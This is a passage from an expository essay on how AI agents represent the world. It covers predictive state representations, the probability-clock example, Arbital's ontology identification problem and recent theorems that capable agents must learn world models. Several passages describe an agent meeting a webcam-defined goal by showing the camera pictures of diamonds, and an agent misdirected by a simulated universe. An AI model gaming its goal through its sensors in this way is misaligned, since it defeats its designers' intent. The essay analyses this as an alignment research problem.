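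A kitchen robot can ignore these correlations, since they don't show up in the readings from its cameras and scales. Physicists have also developed causal models whose hidden causes can be quantum systems. Still, the experiments show that a classical network with a faithful distribution is a substantive assumption about the world, even with no limit on its hidden variables.

### Predicting sequences without hidden states

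An agent that follows the apricot over time uses a hidden Markov model with two states. *Predictive state representations*, which Littman, Sutton and Singh introduced in 2001, model the same process without hidden states. They summarise the agent's history by its predictions for a set of tests. The prediction for a test is the probability of certain readings if the agent takes certain actions.

For the camera, one test is enough. In the earlier example, a report raised the agent's belief that an apricot would be there at the next step to 0.755. With the same camera rates, the probability of another report is 0.113 + 0.837 × 0.755, or about 0.745. The agent can store 0.745 instead of 0.755, update it after every reading, and predict the camera's readings just as well, but nothing in its state then refers to an apricot. Converting 0.745 back into a probability about the plate requires the camera's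 hit and false-alarm rates, which belong to the hidden-state model.

Any environment with k hidden states has a predictive representation with at most k tests. But an environment with a k-test representation may need more than k hidden states, as Herbert Jaeger showed with *observable operator models*, a closely related framework. A hidden Markov model has one matrix for each possible reading. To find the probability of a sequence of readings, we start with the vector of initial state probabilities, multiply by the matrix for each reading in turn, and add the entries of the result. The matrix entries are probabilities, so none can be negative. Jaeger's models use the same calculation but allow negative entries, as long as every sequence gets a valid probability.

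His example of what this adds is the *probability clock*. Here is a version of it. A lamp either flashes or stays dark at each step. If it has been dark for t steps since the last flash, it stays dark at the next step with probability

½ · (2 + cos(t + 1)) / (2 + cos t),

with the angles in radians.

| Dark steps since the last flash | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
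| Probability that the next step is dark | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.34 |

An observable operator model needs only three numbers to track the lamp: 1, cos t and sin t. Every dark step rotates the last two by one radian, and every flash resets them.

No hidden Markov model with finitely many states can reproduce this lamp. During a long run of identical readings, such a model's predictions must approach either a constant or a cycle that lasts a whole number of steps. The lamp's probabilities do neither, because they repeat every 2π steps and π is irrational.

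The practical loss is small. A hidden variable that counts dark steps up to 20 gives the right probabilities until a dark run exceeds 20 steps, which happens after fewer than one flash in a million. If the count can grow without limit, the model is exact, so the restriction comes from having finitely many hidden values, not from using a causal network. But an agent that uses hidden states may need twenty of them when three numbers would be enough.

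A designer gives up more by using a predictive representation instead, because it merges any two states of the world that give the same predictions for every test. An apricot and a fake that no available action can expose become the same state, so the designer can't define a goal on that state that favors the real apricot. A causal network can contain separate variables for the two, although the agent can't tell from its readings which one is present.

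### Arbitrary programs

The broadest alternative is to let the agent consider every computer program that predicts its inputs. AIXI, the ideal learner described earlier, does this. Its variant AIXI-tl considers only programs below a given length and running time. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses AIXI-tl to explain why so much generality makes it hard to give an agent an environmental goal.

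The example is an agent with vast computing power that should turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond seems easy to define as carbon atoms each bound to four others. But suppose the program that best predicts the agent's webcam is a long list of instructions, found by searching through all such lists. The designers can interpret its outputs by matching them to the webcam's signal, but they don't know what anything else in the program stands for, and there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in it. The program might even simulate a universe in which an intelligent civilisation evolves, and then get that civilisation to predict the webcam. To count real diamonds, the designers would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation, and hope it had worked out how many diamonds there were outside the simulation. In practice they can only define the goal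 in terms of the webcam's signal, and the agent can satisfy that goal by showing the webcam pictures of diamonds.

Arbital suggests limiting the agent to hypotheses whose structure people can read, and gives dynamic Bayesian networks as an unrealistic but simple example. Looking for the cause of a picture of a diamond makes sense in a causal network but not in an arbitrary program.

The restriction excludes little. Arbital claims, without a proof or citation, that dynamic Bayesian networks can represent any computer with a fixed amount of memory. In such a network, each bit of memory has its own variable at each time step, with arrows from the bits at the previous step that the computer uses to calculate it. One gigabyte of memory takes about eight billion variables per time step.

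But this flexibility can bring the original problem back. If the best network is a simulation of some opaque program, its variables are memory cells, and the cause of a picture of a diamond is a pattern spread over thousands of them. The designers benefit only if the networks that predict well and have high prior probability also contain a variable for diamond. An agent could favour such networks by giving more weight to those with few variables and arrows, but nobody has shown that this reliably finds the variables people care about.

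A narrower restriction can fail worse. Arbital describes an agent, AIXI-atomic, whose hypotheses are all universes made of indivisible atoms, as physicists might have described them in 1900. Counting diamonds is easy for this agent because every hypothesis contains a list of atoms and their bonds. But real atoms are divisible and obey quantum physics. When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest explanation it can consider is an enormous computer, made of indivisible atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's webcam. It would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary universe outside the computer, and would behave as if diamonds made of protons and neutrons had no value.

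Moving a goal from one set of variables to another can also require a decision about values. Once an agent knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee counts as a person once we know which abilities make up a mind.

A commenter on the article objected that the diamond example makes the problem look stranger than it is, because nobody expects to write a definition of diamond directly into an agent's model. Designers would have the agent learn the concept from what it perceives, and the same learning process could work out what the word refers to after a change in physics. This is a good argument against handwritten definitions, but a less convincing one against the need for a readable model. If an agent learns "diamond" from labelled images, the concept it learns must still refer to either diamonds or whatever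 makes the images look right, and a causal network lets the designers state the difference.

Stating the difference is not enough, because the impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues holds even though they give every variable in the environment a unique name that a question can use. According to Arbital, Christiano identified a separate problem with the idea of a most probable cause. An agent that can model distant superintelligences might conclude that one of them is probably simulating it, and that superintelligence could then decide what the "cause" of the agent's sense data was.

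### Must capable agents learn causal networks anyway?

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem that seems to support the claim that every capable agent must learn a causal network. If that were true, designers could assume such a network without losing any important generality.

The agent makes one decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. The environment can change in known ways. A *local intervention* changes a variable by a rule that ignores all other variables, such as fixing its value or swapping 0 and 1. A mixture applies one of several local interventions at random. Suppose the agent makes the best decision under every mixture of local interventions on every variable in the environment. Then someone who knows the utility function can use the agent's decisions alone to recover the causal graph and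 all its probabilities, for every variable that directly or indirectly affects the utility.

The proof finds the probability at which the agent switches its guess. Suppose the agent has to guess whether the scale will register weight, without seeing any sensor, and earns 1 if it is right. We tell it that somebody will put an apricot on the plate with probability q, and will otherwise hold the scale at zero. The scale then registers weight with probability 0.9q, so the agent should guess "weight" once q is above 0.556. From that switching point, we can calculate the scale's hit rate as 0.5/0.556, or 0.9. If somebody instead leaves the plate empty with probability q and otherwise presses on the scale, the agent switches at q = 0.526, which gives a false-alarm rate of 0.05. The two rates differ, so apricots affect the scale.

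The theorem has several conditions.

- The decision must not affect the utility by changing the environment, a limit that came up earlier. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, report that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.
- The best decision must depend on the environment's probabilities. If one choice were always best, an agent could make it without learning anything.
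- The result holds for "almost all" environments. It fails, for example, when a variable changes only how much the utility varies and leaves its average the same. Such exceptions have zero volume, but engineered systems like the heating controller can be among them.

The network can be approximately recovered even if the agent isn't optimal. If the agent's expected utility is always within δ of the best possible, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, though weak arrows may go undetected. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct network is enough to make nearly optimal decisions under these interventions.

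However, the theorem can't show that assuming a causal network is harmless, because it assumes that the environment is a causal Bayesian network that includes every common cause. Richens and Everitt justify this assumption with Reichenbach's principle, which Bell's inequality and Sober's example of bread prices and sea levels both call into question. The theorem therefore shows only that if the environment is a causal network, an agent that copes with every local intervention must have learned that network. It doesn't cover environments with loops or an unknown number of objects.

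The theorem also does not provide a way to find the variables, since whoever recovers the network must already have a list of them to describe the interventions to the agent. The agent's learned knowledge is in its policy, the rule that links its situation to its decisions, and may not correspond to any component that designers could find and attach a goal to.

The result also limits what training can achieve. An agent that passively watches the camera and the scale can't tell whether one affects the other, so it can't in general learn to cope with interventions on both.

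### Agents that pursue many goals

A later theorem drops the requirement that the agent cope with changes to its environment and asks it to pursue many goals in a fixed one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and reach from one another. The rules don't change over time. The goals consist of up to n steps in sequence, or a choice between several such sequences. If the agent's chance of achieving every goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, its policy determines the probability P of each transition to within

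√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose a robot's grip succeeds 90% of the time, and the robot is at most 10% worse than the best possible agent on goals of up to 101 steps. We can then estimate the grip's success rate to within about 0.045 from the robot's choices. We offer it two goals, gripping successfully at most k times in a series of attempts, or more than k times, and it has to commit to one with its first action. We again look for a switch, raising k until the robot's choice changes, and estimate the success rate from that value of k.

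The assumption has to cover long-term goals. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next state and still reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered fairly accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

This theorem gives less support to the causal assumption than the earlier theorem does. The agent observes the whole state, so the paper leaves open what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. A transition model also doesn't determine the causal relations between variables at the same moment. If the state records both the apricot and the scale's reading, an agent can plan perfectly from the joint probabilities of their next values, without knowing which affects the other. Coping with changes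 to the environment therefore takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing many goals in it.

### What hidden variables must an agent learn?

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state. The failure rate δ must now be below one half. The extension applies to goals defined on the true hidden states, so an agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has done so. In an extreme case, every state looks the same to the agent, but it can still achieve these goals as often as any agent could by choosing its first action well and then acting at random. The theorem still applies because choosing the first action well requires the right transition probability.

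Cifuentes points out, however, that if the goals concern observations, an agent may be optimal without knowing the underlying world at all. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent has learned about the hidden causes if its designers can train it only on sensor data.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) weakens the requirement that an agent do well on every goal, asking only that it do well on average. The agent bets on which of two outcomes will happen. If the better bet wins 75% of the time and the agent's average success is 5% below the best possible, it makes the worse bet 7.5% of the time. An agent that does well on average must therefore distinguish most of the situations that call for different bets.

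When the state is hidden, this argument yields predictive states, not hidden causes. As Nayebi explains, different hidden dynamics can produce the same observable behaviour for every goal up to a given length, so we can't infer the real dynamics from good performance. Good performance does require a memory that distinguishes histories with sufficiently different predictions for the tests in question. But the difficulty with predictive state representations returns, because an agent can fully meet this requirement and still have no variable for the apricot.

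Yamin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for an agent that isn't told which of several environments it is in. If two environments call for different actions in the same observed state, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must usually have different memories when it reaches that state. Suppose a good agent gets there at least 90% of the time, discounting reduces rewards there to 90% of their value, and the right actions earn 1 more reward than the wrong ones. If the agent's total reward is within 0.1 of the best possible in both environments, its distributions of memories in the two environments must differ by at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

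Yamin and colleagues' theorem doesn't require an agent to distinguish between two environments when the same action is good enough in both. Suppose two kitchens look alike, but one has a bowl of real apricots and the other has a bowl of wax ones. An agent that has to make the camera report an apricot can take a fruit from the bowl in either kitchen, so it needn't remember anything that tells the kitchens apart. An agent that has to feed somebody must go to the shop if the apricots are wax, so the theorem requires it to remember a difference between the kitchens, such as how heavy the fruit felt when it last picked one up.
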